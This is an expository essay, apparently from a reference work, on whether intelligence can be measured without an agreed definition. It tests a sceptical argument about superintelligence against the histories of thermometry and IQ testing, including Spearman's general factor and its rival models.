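# Defining intelligence, and whether something without an agreed definition can be measured or exceeded

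## The argument from the missing definition

Intelligence, in ordinary use, is the capacity to think, reason, understand and learn from experience. Psychologists have had a workable test for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their scale in France, and computer scientists have been trying to build it into machines since the 1950s, but neither profession has settled on a definition. Specialists used to argue about this among themselves. It now matters to the public argument about superintelligence, roughly a machine that far outperforms people at nearly everything, because some sceptics hold that "superintelligence" cannot refer to anything, let alone a danger, while "intelligence" is undefined.

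Two collections of expert opinion record the disagreement. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* printed the views of fourteen leading investigators on what intelligence is, and in 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman collected the views of twenty-four more. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, note that the framework for sorting the 1986 answers has fifty-five categories, and they suspect that the experts had drifted further apart since 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, find more continuity because both groups considered learning and adapting to the environment important. The new emphasis in 1986 was metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Both readings could be right, since experts can agree on the core of a definition and still disagree about the rest.

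Two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), later made a much larger collection. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists some seventy, about half of them from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, professional bodies and AI researchers. Many express the same idea in different words, but some conflict, which becomes clear when they are applied to awkward cases such as a rat that learns a maze by trial and error, or an old-fashioned chess program that searches through moves by fixed rules, plays very well and never improves.

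- Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. That rules out the rat and leaves the program in dispute.
- Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, the 1921 symposium, equated intelligence with the capacity to learn and expressly included animals that learn only by trial and error. So the rat is intelligent and the program is not.
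- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed "the ability to solve hard problems". The program qualifies, learning or no learning; the rat qualifies only if mazes are hard.
- Howard Gardner, known for his theory of multiple intelligences, required problem-solving or products that some culture values. The program then counts as intelligent among people who care about chess, and may stop counting when it crosses a border.

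In the same symposium, Thorndike thought that psychologists sorting pieces of human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but would very seldom agree if they tried to make the division absolute.

A century later the pattern looks almost reversed. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers, most of them academics, between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 80 per cent chose each of three criteria of intelligence: generalization, adaptability and reasoning. But 62 per cent thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and agreement on the criteria did not produce agreement about language models. About 56 per cent of the students called the models of the day intelligent, while about 77 per cent of the senior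 researchers did not. Those models are long out of date, but the split may well persist. Thorndike was talking about people, whom everyone has practice in judging. Nobody has that practice with machines, so the missing definition becomes a problem.

### The four steps

The sceptical argument starts from this record and goes on as follows:

1. Experts have no agreed definition of intelligence.
2. Without an agreed definition, nobody can measure it.
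3. Without measurement, nobody can say that anything exceeds human intelligence.
4. What nobody can measure, or show to exceed us, cannot be a danger. Warnings about superintelligence are therefore empty.

People rarely state all four steps in a row. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), experts warned that "smart" is not a meaningful metric. One of them gave the lack of a widely accepted definition as the reason, which is the move from step 1 to step 2. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, describes a similar dispute among researchers over whether AGI, the usual name for human-level AI, "means anything coherent at all". According to James Flynn in *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), even Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of IQ tests, rejected the concept of intelligence because there was no consensus about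 it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thinks Jensen was mistaken.

Step 1 has the best evidence behind it, but it is less certain than it looks. Legg and Hutter call the usual pessimism too strong because the definitions in their collection overlap so much. Most concern an agent's success at reaching goals and its ability to adapt when goals and surroundings change. *Universal Intelligence*, their longer paper of the same year (Legg and Hutter, 2007), opens with the claim that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" but soon reports a fair degree of consensus among psychologists on its scientific definition and how to measure it. If that consensus is real and step 1 is false, steps 2 to 4 could all still be true, since each only states what follows when something is missing, but they would not apply to intelligence.

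Step 2 relies on the word "measurement", which has no agreed definition either. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. According to Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), its nineteen members debated for seven years without reaching agreement, mainly because they could not agree on what "measurement" means. One member held that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was "in fact meaningless" until somebody explained what adding two sensations would be. The committee was debating a loudness scale that Stevens and a colleague had already published. Philosophers still have no agreed definition of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes several perspectives, some of which treat measurement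 as the estimation of properties that exist independently of us and others as operations that help to fix what a quantity term means. These perspectives are compatible in principle, but they do not add up to one definition that everyone accepts. If the lack of an agreed definition were enough to make a thing impossible, measurement itself would be impossible. This does not show that any particular test measures intelligence, only that the lack of an agreed definition is not enough to rule the tests out.

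*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Carnap held that we should ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, meaning close enough to the old usage, exact, simple, and useful for finding laws, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct. His example was "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists narrowed the word after they had learned much about the animals, and a definition of intelligence might likewise come after we know more about intelligence.

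Step 3 can fail even if step 2 holds. Carnap separated comparative concepts ("warmer") from quantitative ones ("21 degrees"), and people often use the first kind without the second. A parent who stands two children back to back can see which is taller without a tape measure. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence, unlike height, does not lie along one line. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter for a forthcoming collection on AI ethics, raises the same objection, noting that caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have capacities that serve them well and that it is far from obvious how to rank them on a single continuum. This is a serious difficulty when each party is better at some things and worse at others, but less so when one party is better at everything. The chapter grants that a system superior along every dimension is logically possible, though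 it doubts that anyone could build one soon or that it would be much use.

Step 4 seems the weakest. Poisonous mushrooms killed people long before anyone had a unit of toxicity, and viruses can be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans. Someone could accept steps 1 to 3, conclude that "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning, and still worry about what a particular machine can do to a power grid.

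Refuting a step does not settle the dispute for either side, however. If step 4 fails, a warning about superintelligence is meaningful but may still be wrong. If steps 3 and 4 both fail, a sceptic can still argue that nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, a narrower claim that is much harder to refute.

### Constructs, validity and scales

Judging that narrower claim requires some terms from measurement theory. Intelligence is a **construct**, an attribute that testers infer from performance because they can't observe it directly. Driving skill is also a construct, which an examiner infers from watching a candidate check the mirrors and park between two cars.

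An **operational definition** defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. For example, driving skill would be defined as whatever the forty-minute licence test tests. The physicist Percy Bridgman made this approach famous, and the psychologist Edwin Boring gave the best-known version for intelligence, that it is what the tests test. Such a definition ends arguments quickly, but if the skill is nothing more than the test result, the test can never mismeasure it, and a second test with a different route defines a second skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism, as a general doctrine, as extreme and outmoded. Individual operational definitions are still useful, as long as nobody assumes they cover everything the term means.

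**Validity** is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. A driving test that candidates can pass by memorising the route has little validity. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the test, such as accident records. Thorndike (1921) wrote that the value of a test score lies in "prophesying how well a person will do in other intellectual tasks". He expected a twelve-year-old's score to predict book-learning rather accurately, the handling of machines and crops less so, and the understanding of other people perhaps less still. Terman (1921), in the same symposium, agreed that a new test needs outside criteria and should not be judged only by its correlation with older tests. But he warned against using just any criterion, since a low correlation with success as a streetcar driver is no reason to condemn an intelligence test. Choosing a criterion therefore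 takes some prior idea of what intelligence is. Without an agreed definition, people can still check what a score predicts, but they may dispute which predictions show that the test is valid.

The remaining tool concerns the numbers themselves. Stevens proposed to sort scales by asking how far one can change the numbers without spoiling their purpose. Numbers on football shirts are mere labels, and one can swap them at will. The other three types carry more:

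| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | What one may then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | A is ahead of B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar years | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | A leads B by as much as B leads C |
| Ratio | Length, duration | x′ = ax, with a positive | A has twice as much as B |

The zero on an interval scale is arbitrary, which is why 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and one number is no longer double the other. An ordinal scale is weaker still because it gives only an order. Suppose three programs score 10, 20 and 30 on an ordinal test. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which are equally valid because the order is unchanged. But the second program, which was halfway between the other two, is now 300 points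 from one and 500 from the other, so the original scores did not establish that it was halfway between them in whatever the test measures.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, while noting that psychologists try to make them approximate interval scales. He did not forbid averaging such scores, since the practice often leads to fruitful results, but he warned that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians think even this classification does harm. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it as a guide for designing statistical software, and say that its users ignore both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the table as a rulebook for statistics, but it does not justify the word "halfway" in the example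 of the three programs.

### What a distance would require

In April 2024, Axios reported, Elon Musk was predicting AI smarter than any one human by the end of the following year, while Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, put human-level AI far in the distance. Chen complains that many people expect AI to surpass humans and yet "no one can clearly explain the width of the gap". A gap with a width is a stronger idea than a gap. To state a distance from superintelligence, one would need roughly what a driver needs to say how far it is to the next town:

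- a scale on which differences mean something, so at least an interval scale (the odometer has to count equal kilometres);
- a known location for the end point, the score at which superintelligence begins;
- a known relation between the scale and the abilities that matter, since otherwise the road may lead to some other town.

Suppose skilled people average 50 points on a test and the best AI system gains 10 points a year. If the points are only ordinal, a gain of 10 a year does not show a steady pace. If the points are equal intervals, the pace is steady, but nobody can calculate how many years remain without an end point. Using the test's maximum score of 100 would give only the date when the system reaches that maximum. Even a well-chosen end point would be only a score, unless a system that reached it could also do the research, persuasion or hacking that people hope for or fear.

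The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes an early wording, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His later and now standard wording drops "smarter": a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The change helps because "smarter" depends on the missing definition of intelligence, whereas people already judge performance in a domain by that domain's own standards, such as whether a proof holds or a diagnosis was right. The definition leaves open how much is "greatly" and which domains are "of interest", so people could disagree about borderline systems and still recognise a clear case. But it compares performances without naming a unit, so it can't be used to express the remaining distance to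 superintelligence as a number.

Eight cases test the four steps and the idea of a distance: temperature, IQ, a mathematical formula for intelligence, chess ratings, indices that combine many AI benchmarks, OpenAI's 2026 proposal to use perplexity (how well a model predicts text) as a yardstick, attempts to write superintelligence into law, and harms that occurred before there was a unit to measure them. They show what people had defined, what they measured, how far they could rely on the numbers, and how they managed without numbers.

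## Temperature: measured before anyone could define it

In 1847 the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published comparisons of air thermometers that agreed to within about 0.3 °C at temperatures up to 340 °C. Physicists did not agree on what these instruments measured. Many thought that heat was a fluid called caloric and that temperature was the density of its free part. Others thought that heat was motion, but they disagreed about temperature. Count Rumford had identified it with the frequency at which particles vibrate, John Herapath with their velocity, and John Waterston with their mass times the square of their velocity. If step 2 of the sceptical argument is true, and nobody can measure a thing without an agreed definition, then Regnault could not have been measuring anything.

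In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang explains how physicists came to measure temperature before they could define it. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, divide the history into stages: bodily sensation, then instruments that could only rank temperatures, then numbered thermometers calibrated with freezing and boiling water, and later with steam.

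### Hands, thermoscopes and boiling water

People can rank things by hotness using touch, but not reliably. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a basin of lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, an early device in which a fluid expands and contracts in a tube without a numbered scale, shows the same level anywhere in the basin, so people trusted it over touch. Yet they had come to trust it because it mostly matched what they felt, rising near a fire and sinking in snow. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard has to agree reasonably well with the old one, and can then correct it in particular cases.

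A thermoscope gives an ordinal scale. To get numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. Over about 150 years they tried candle flames, melting butter, the greatest heat of summer, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand could endure. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". A thermoscope could rule out bad candidates, because checking whether its fluid returned to the same mark didn't require numbers.

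Water does not always boil at the same temperature, which caused trouble for people who wanted to use its boiling point as a fixed point for thermometers. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George III's instrument maker that marked two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to resolve the problem. One of its members, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, had already spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The airless water reached 112.2 °C before it exploded into steam. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in glass and at 100 °C in metal. Chang doubted these reports, so he repeated the experiments in a London laboratory. The boiling temperature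 varied by 3 °C between vessels, and water without air reached 108 or 109 °C.

These investigators had shown that water does not always boil at 100 °C by using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. This was reasonable because one class of boiling was steady enough to calibrate a thermometer, which investigators could then use to study the odd cases. According to a supplement to Chang's article, *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?*, the temperature of superheated water drops once steady boiling starts, and ordinary water, full of air and in a slightly dirty pot, rarely superheats much. The committee's remedy was to hang the thermometer in the steam rather than the water.

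Nobody could convincingly explain why steam should be steadier. Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, had a theory, but De Luc did not believe it. *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, another supplement, reports that De Luc went along with the recommendation because the steam readings held steady. A century later the meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool well below the supposed fixed point without condensing if the air contains no dust, so the standard had worked partly because ordinary air is dusty.

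### Two thermometers in one bath

Suppose, then, that the two fixed points are secure. A maker marks 0 where the fluid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in steam, and divides the length between them into a hundred equal parts. He does this for mercury, for alcohol and for water, and puts all three thermometers into the same series of baths. The NYU notes give Chang's figures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
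|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three columns put the five baths in the same order. They disagree about distances. By the mercury thermometer the third bath is exactly halfway between ice and steam, and by the alcohol thermometer it is nearer to ice. The obvious way to settle this is to find out which fluid expands evenly as temperature rises, and here the maker is stuck. Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike):

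1. The maker wants to measure a quantity X, here temperature.
2. He cannot observe X directly, so he infers it from something he can observe, Y, here the height of a column of fluid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, or X = f(Y).
4. To discover or test f by experiment he would have to know X as well as Y, and X is what he does not yet know how to measure.

Checking that mercury expands evenly with temperature already requires a thermometer. A second mercury thermometer would prove nothing, and an alcohol one would only bring back the disagreement between the two liquids.

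The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands more evenly until people choose a standard fluid by convention. This would remove the problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes the choice of standard look arbitrary and permanent. Scientists actually chose their standards based on evidence and later replaced them with ones they judged more accurate.

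### Correcting the thermometer with the thermometer

De Luc tried to produce a known temperature without using a thermometer. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water must be halfway between the two. On his scale water boiled at 80, so a true thermometer in the mixture should read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. On this evidence, mercury was the most accurate of the three.

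But the method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton thought this was false, and wrote in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until somebody settled the point. Settling it would mean warming water degree by degree, which takes a thermometer, so De Luc had improved the evidence but his reasoning was still circular.

Regnault argued that, whatever the true temperature is, thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. In a bath where his air thermometer read 350 °C, mercury in crystal glass read 360.5 °C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers did much better. He filled two of them to different densities, and up to 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. The test relies on almost no theory of heat, but it assumes that a real physical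 property cannot have two values in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it.

*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) stresses that Regnault had shown only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals, and that he had to judge when the agreement was good enough. Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly. When he tried another gas, its readings differed from air's by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C. His air apparatus even relied on the discredited mercury thermometers it was meant to replace, which he used to find the temperature of the air left in the connecting tubes. He could defend this because the amount of air was small and because mercury and air agree closely below 100 °C.

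William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance. He made a first attempt in 1848. His second definition, of 1854, uses an imaginary heat engine with no friction or other losses, which takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives out heat Q₂ to a cold one. The ratio of the two absolute temperatures is then the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

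If the engine takes in 400 units of heat, turns 100 into work and gives out the other 300, the hot body's absolute temperature is four-thirds of the cold body's. This is a ratio scale, so it now makes sense to say that the hot body is a third hotter.

Nobody can build such an engine. But an ideal gas would follow Kelvin's scale exactly. Kelvin and James Joule estimated how far a real gas departs from an ideal one by forcing it through a narrow opening and measuring how much it cooled. By their figures, which the NYU notes reproduce, an air thermometer reads 40.04 when it should read 40, and 299.59 when it should read 300. Air had therefore been a good choice, but their calculation itself relied on temperatures they had taken from air thermometers.

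The notes describe a way of dealing with this that Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier introduced in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and φ is a small correction for the gas's departure from the ideal. The cooling experiments gave φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³, with p₀ the standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The formula for the correction contains T, the very thing one is trying to find. The procedure is:

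1. Pretend that the air thermometer is right and use its reading for T.
2. Calculate φ from that reading.
3. Use φ to correct the thermometer.
4. Put the corrected reading back into the formula and repeat.

Near 100 °C and at standard pressure, φ is about 0.00046. If the first reading was wrong by a whole degree, φ changes by only about 0.000004, less than one per cent, so the second round of correction alters almost nothing. The starting assumption was false but close, and the procedure is not very sensitive to it. Strictly, one should still show that the corrections keep shrinking for each gas and that different gases converge on the same temperature, but Chang notes that Joule and Kelvin stopped after a single correction.

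Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In the third bath, the mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by 6 degrees. The air thermometer and Kelvin's scale differ by about 0.04 degrees in that region, and mercury is close to both, so the maker can now say that the alcohol thermometer was wrong. He can keep using it if he writes "50" next to the old 44 mark and spaces the other marks unevenly to match.

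### Bridgman and the concept as a set of operations

Bridgman, who made operational definitions famous, had a similar problem with pressure. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new ways of measuring. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he drew a radical conclusion about concepts in general: "The concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Each different set of operations therefore defines a different concept. By this standard, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are strictly two concepts that share a name.

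The standard objection, as with the two driving tests, is that every instrument gets its own concept. Regnault's mercury thermometers would have measured "crystal-glass temperature" and "ordinary-glass temperature", so their readings of 360.5 and 354 would not conflict, yet he rejected mercury because they did. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would lose the simple laws it looks for if its concepts multiplied in this way. Bridgman's partial answer was that scientists may keep one name for practical purposes as long as the operations agree wherever their ranges overlap. According to Chang's *Operationalism* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman later admitted that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context" and complained of having created a Frankenstein.

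His warning about applying a concept beyond the range of its instruments has held up better. In the 1730s the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F in Siberia, but the mercury in his thermometer had frozen. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns were far too hot for mercury, so he made a new scale from the shrinkage of clay pieces, with zero at red heat. He later converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver. The conversion put silver's melting point at 4,717 °F, while the modern figure is 1,763 °F.

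Wedgwood's critics could see that something was wrong with his scale without having a trustworthy instrument of their own. The chemist John Frederic Daniell pointed out that anyone who works with silver crucibles knows how soon silver melts after it turns bright red. Rival methods, such as the expansion of platinum and the melting of ice, also gave much lower temperatures. NYU quotes Chang's judgment that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. On Bridgman's strict view, Daniell had no grounds to object, because Wedgwood's operations defined Wedgwood's concept. But people knew a good deal about heat besides how to measure it, for example that a longer fire makes a pot hotter, and this knowledge still applied inside the kiln.

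The case bears on step 3 of the sceptical argument, that nobody can say anything exceeds human intelligence without measuring it. Potters were right that a kiln was hotter than boiling mercury before anyone could say by how much. Wedgwood's mistake was to put a number on the heat. Someone might likewise have good grounds for saying that a machine is beyond the range of human tests, but poor grounds for assigning it any score beyond that range.

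### How far the analogy goes

Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, use temperature as a detailed example of what psychology might learn from physics. The history of temperature refutes step 2 as a general principle, because physicists measured temperature long before they agreed on a definition, and measuring it helped them find one. A sceptic in 1700 could have cited the confusion over fixed points as good evidence that nobody could ever measure temperature, but would have been wrong.

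We can't infer from this that intelligence will follow the same course. In Chang's account, Regnault's test could have failed in two ways: several types of thermometer might each have been consistent but disagreed with the others, or no type might have been consistent. Being able to order things from cold to hot did not guarantee that temperature was a quantity. The Mohs scale, for example, numbers minerals from 1 to 10 in order of hardness, based on which scratches which, but it is still only an ordinal scale. The psychologist Joel Michell doubts that mental attributes are quantities at all.

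Thermometry had instruments that converged, which requires more than correlation. In the table of baths, the mercury and alcohol readings correlate at 0.998. Mercury and water correlate at 0.96, although mercury reads 50 where water reads 26. A correlation that high between two different intelligence tests would be exceptional, but it would not show that both tests measure the same gap between two people.

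Physicists also found laws that tied temperature to other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas or the work done by an engine, and each law offered a new way to check the thermometer. Intelligence scores also predict things, such as school marks, but no known law fixes differences in intelligence the way Kelvin's ratio of heats fixes temperature. Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests, cannot manage its circularity as physicists managed theirs. In her view, its numbers are useful for prediction but do not justify conclusions about the mind itself. That is a fair description of the current gap, but it is harder to show that psychometrics cannot close it. About 250 years passed between the first attempts at fixed points and Kelvin's second definition, and intelligence tests have existed for about 120.

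Physicists did find a single quantity, temperature, but only after separating it from others that people also called heat. A bathtub of warm water holds more heat than a cup of boiling water but has a lower temperature. "Intelligence" may need similar sorting, and the result may be several quantities or none. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt describe "Ballung concepts", such as poverty, which are too varied for a single scale to capture fully. If intelligence is one of these, better tests will give a fuller profile of a person or a machine, but never a single number.

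Even with a good scale, people may not be able to work out how far away an end point is. Before Kelvin, several investigators used caloric theory to calculate how far absolute zero, the complete absence of heat, was below the melting point of ice. William Irvine placed absolute zero at −900 °F. Dalton's results ranged from −4,000 to −11,000 °F, and Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace's ranged from −600 to −14,000 °C. The correct value is about −273 °C, or −460 °F. Better thermometers would not have fixed these errors, because the theory used to calculate absolute zero from the readings was wrong.

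## IQ: a century of measuring without agreement

The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the new intelligence tests in a series for the *New Republic*. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (Lippmann, 1922), he warned that people easily mistake a test for something like a ruler because the results are numbers. A ruler works equally well on soldiers and bricks because people have learned to separate length from the objects that have it, but nobody had done the same for intelligence.

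The following year the same magazine published psychologist Edwin Boring's explanation of the tests, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), which contains the best-known operational definition of intelligence. Boring began with what testers had observed. People differ widely in their scores and can't change them much by trying. A second test puts the same people in roughly the same order. Children improve until they are about fourteen but mostly keep their rank. He concluded that psychologists should start by defining measurable intelligence as whatever ability earns people high scores: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

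Boring called this definition narrow and regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word. Accepting it meant giving up any claim about the mind as a whole. Army psychologists had recently put the average American adult's "mental age" at about fourteen, and people were exclaiming that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that people also stop growing taller at about twenty, and nobody worried about that. The intelligence measured by tests stopped growing in adolescence, but skill and knowledge presumably kept accumulating. The army also had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests.

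In return, Boring got a fixed subject to study. An investigator could compare test scores with anything else measurable and extend the definition as results came in. Boring also thought that tests with different contents agreed because they shared a "common factor", though people often quote his sentence as an admission that the tests measure nothing in particular. His claim about a common factor was factual and could have been false. If every test had ranked people differently, his definition would have produced as many intelligences as tests, a problem Bridgman later had with his instruments.

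### A general factor from four school subjects

The evidence for a common factor was already nineteen years old. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, put off the question of what intelligence is, noting that physicists routinely measure things "whose real nature is concealed from view", such as electricity. He collected examination results, teachers' opinions of their pupils, ratings of common sense, and tests of how well children could distinguish tones, weights or shades. Children who did well at one thing tended to do well at the others. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold, and researchers have found it repeatedly since.

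These are some of his correlations for boys at a preparatory school. A correlation of 1 would mean that a boy's standing in one subject fixed his standing in the other, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

| | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.51 |

Suppose that a single general factor, g, is responsible for all six numbers. Each subject then has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. If c, f and e are the loadings of classics, French and English, then 0.83 should equal c × f, and so on. The loadings can be worked out as follows:

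1. Multiply the two correlations that involve classics and divide by the one that does not. Since (cf × ce) / fe = c², this gives c² = 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.966, and c is about 0.98.
2. Repeat this with the other two sets of three subjects that include classics. They give 0.96 and 0.98, so 0.97 is a fair average.
3. Do the same for the other subjects. French comes out at 0.86, English at 0.79 and music at 0.65.
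4. Multiply the loadings back together as a check. French and music should correlate at 0.86 × 0.65 = 0.56, and the observed figure is 0.57.

All six products fall within 0.02 of Spearman's figures, a close fit that was not guaranteed, because four loadings cannot reproduce every possible set of six correlations. Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences between boys in that subject that g accounts for, which is 94 per cent in classics and 42 per cent in music. A weighted average of a boy's marks estimates his position on g, and an IQ score is roughly this kind of average. Spearman's other two measures, mathematics and telling tones apart, fit less closely, and explaining scores on modern test batteries also requires narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability.

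### What might produce the pattern

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, distinguish two things that people call g. Psychometric g is the result of the calculation above, a summary of the correlations, and it is well established. Psychological g would be something in people that produces the correlations, and its existence is much more controversial.

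Spearman believed in the second kind and later described it as mental energy. More recent candidates include processing speed, working memory capacity, brain size and neural efficiency. If one of them is right, g is a property of each person, and a test detects it much as a thermometer detects temperature. But Kovacs (2016) points out that nobody has yet identified a causal factor behind g, if there is one.

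Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that dice could produce Spearman's pattern without a general factor. In his mature theory, the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the expected correlation between two tests as √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of all the bonds that each test draws on. If classics draws on 94 bonds out of 100 and music on 42, they will share about 39, and the correlation will be √(0.94 × 0.42), or 0.63, which is the value Spearman observed.

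Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to this theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they ought to use few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which look closely related, correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general loss. Tredoux adds that a bond able to help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that Thomson had therefore only divided Spearman's g into parts.

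Even so, whether g is one thing or a count of many matters for understanding the brain. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), David Bartholomew and colleagues fitted a modern version of the bonds model and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. More test scores of the usual kind will therefore not show which model is right.

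The mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues drops the shared ingredient altogether. They compare the mind to a lake. Someone who surveyed many lakes might find that those with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plants, and could calculate a general factor of lake quality. There need not be any single substance that good lakes have more of, because clean water helps plants and plants help fish. In the same way, a good short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for thinking, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The model describes the growth of each ability xᵢ with an equation borrowed from ecology:

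dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the ability's rate of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is the ability's own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

For example, if a child's only two abilities are vocabulary and memory, each with a limit of 10, and each helps the other with M = 0.2, both level off at 12.5. A second child has the same limit for vocabulary but a limit of 14 for memory. This child's memory reaches 16.7, and vocabulary also rises, to 13.3. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and independently, the final abilities correlate at about 0.38. So a positive manifold can appear without a common cause at the start.

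Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer another alternative to a single cause, process-overlap theory. They propose that most tests use some of the same general processes for controlling attention and thought, and that a weakness in one can lower a person's scores on many tests.

### Intelligence as an index

In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), the psychologists van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue that Boring's definition is correct if the mutualism model is right, though they note that psychology students learn early on that it is silly. A score on g is then an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices, which summarises how companies are doing but does not cause any of them to do well.

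If g is an index, like the cost of living, changing the tests changes what is measured. Statisticians calculate the cost of living from a basket of goods, and if they replace bread with flights, they have a different index. Nobody can say that one basket is the true one, though one may be more useful for setting pensions. If g is a common cause, the choice of tests matters only for accuracy, as with two good thermometers. The 2014 paper concludes that on the index view, looking for a gene or a brain area for g is as pointless as looking for an organ of health. The components of g, such as working memory, may well have their own places in the brain. On this view, the best test is the one that best predicts whatever the tester cares about, and it might even include the number of books a person owns.

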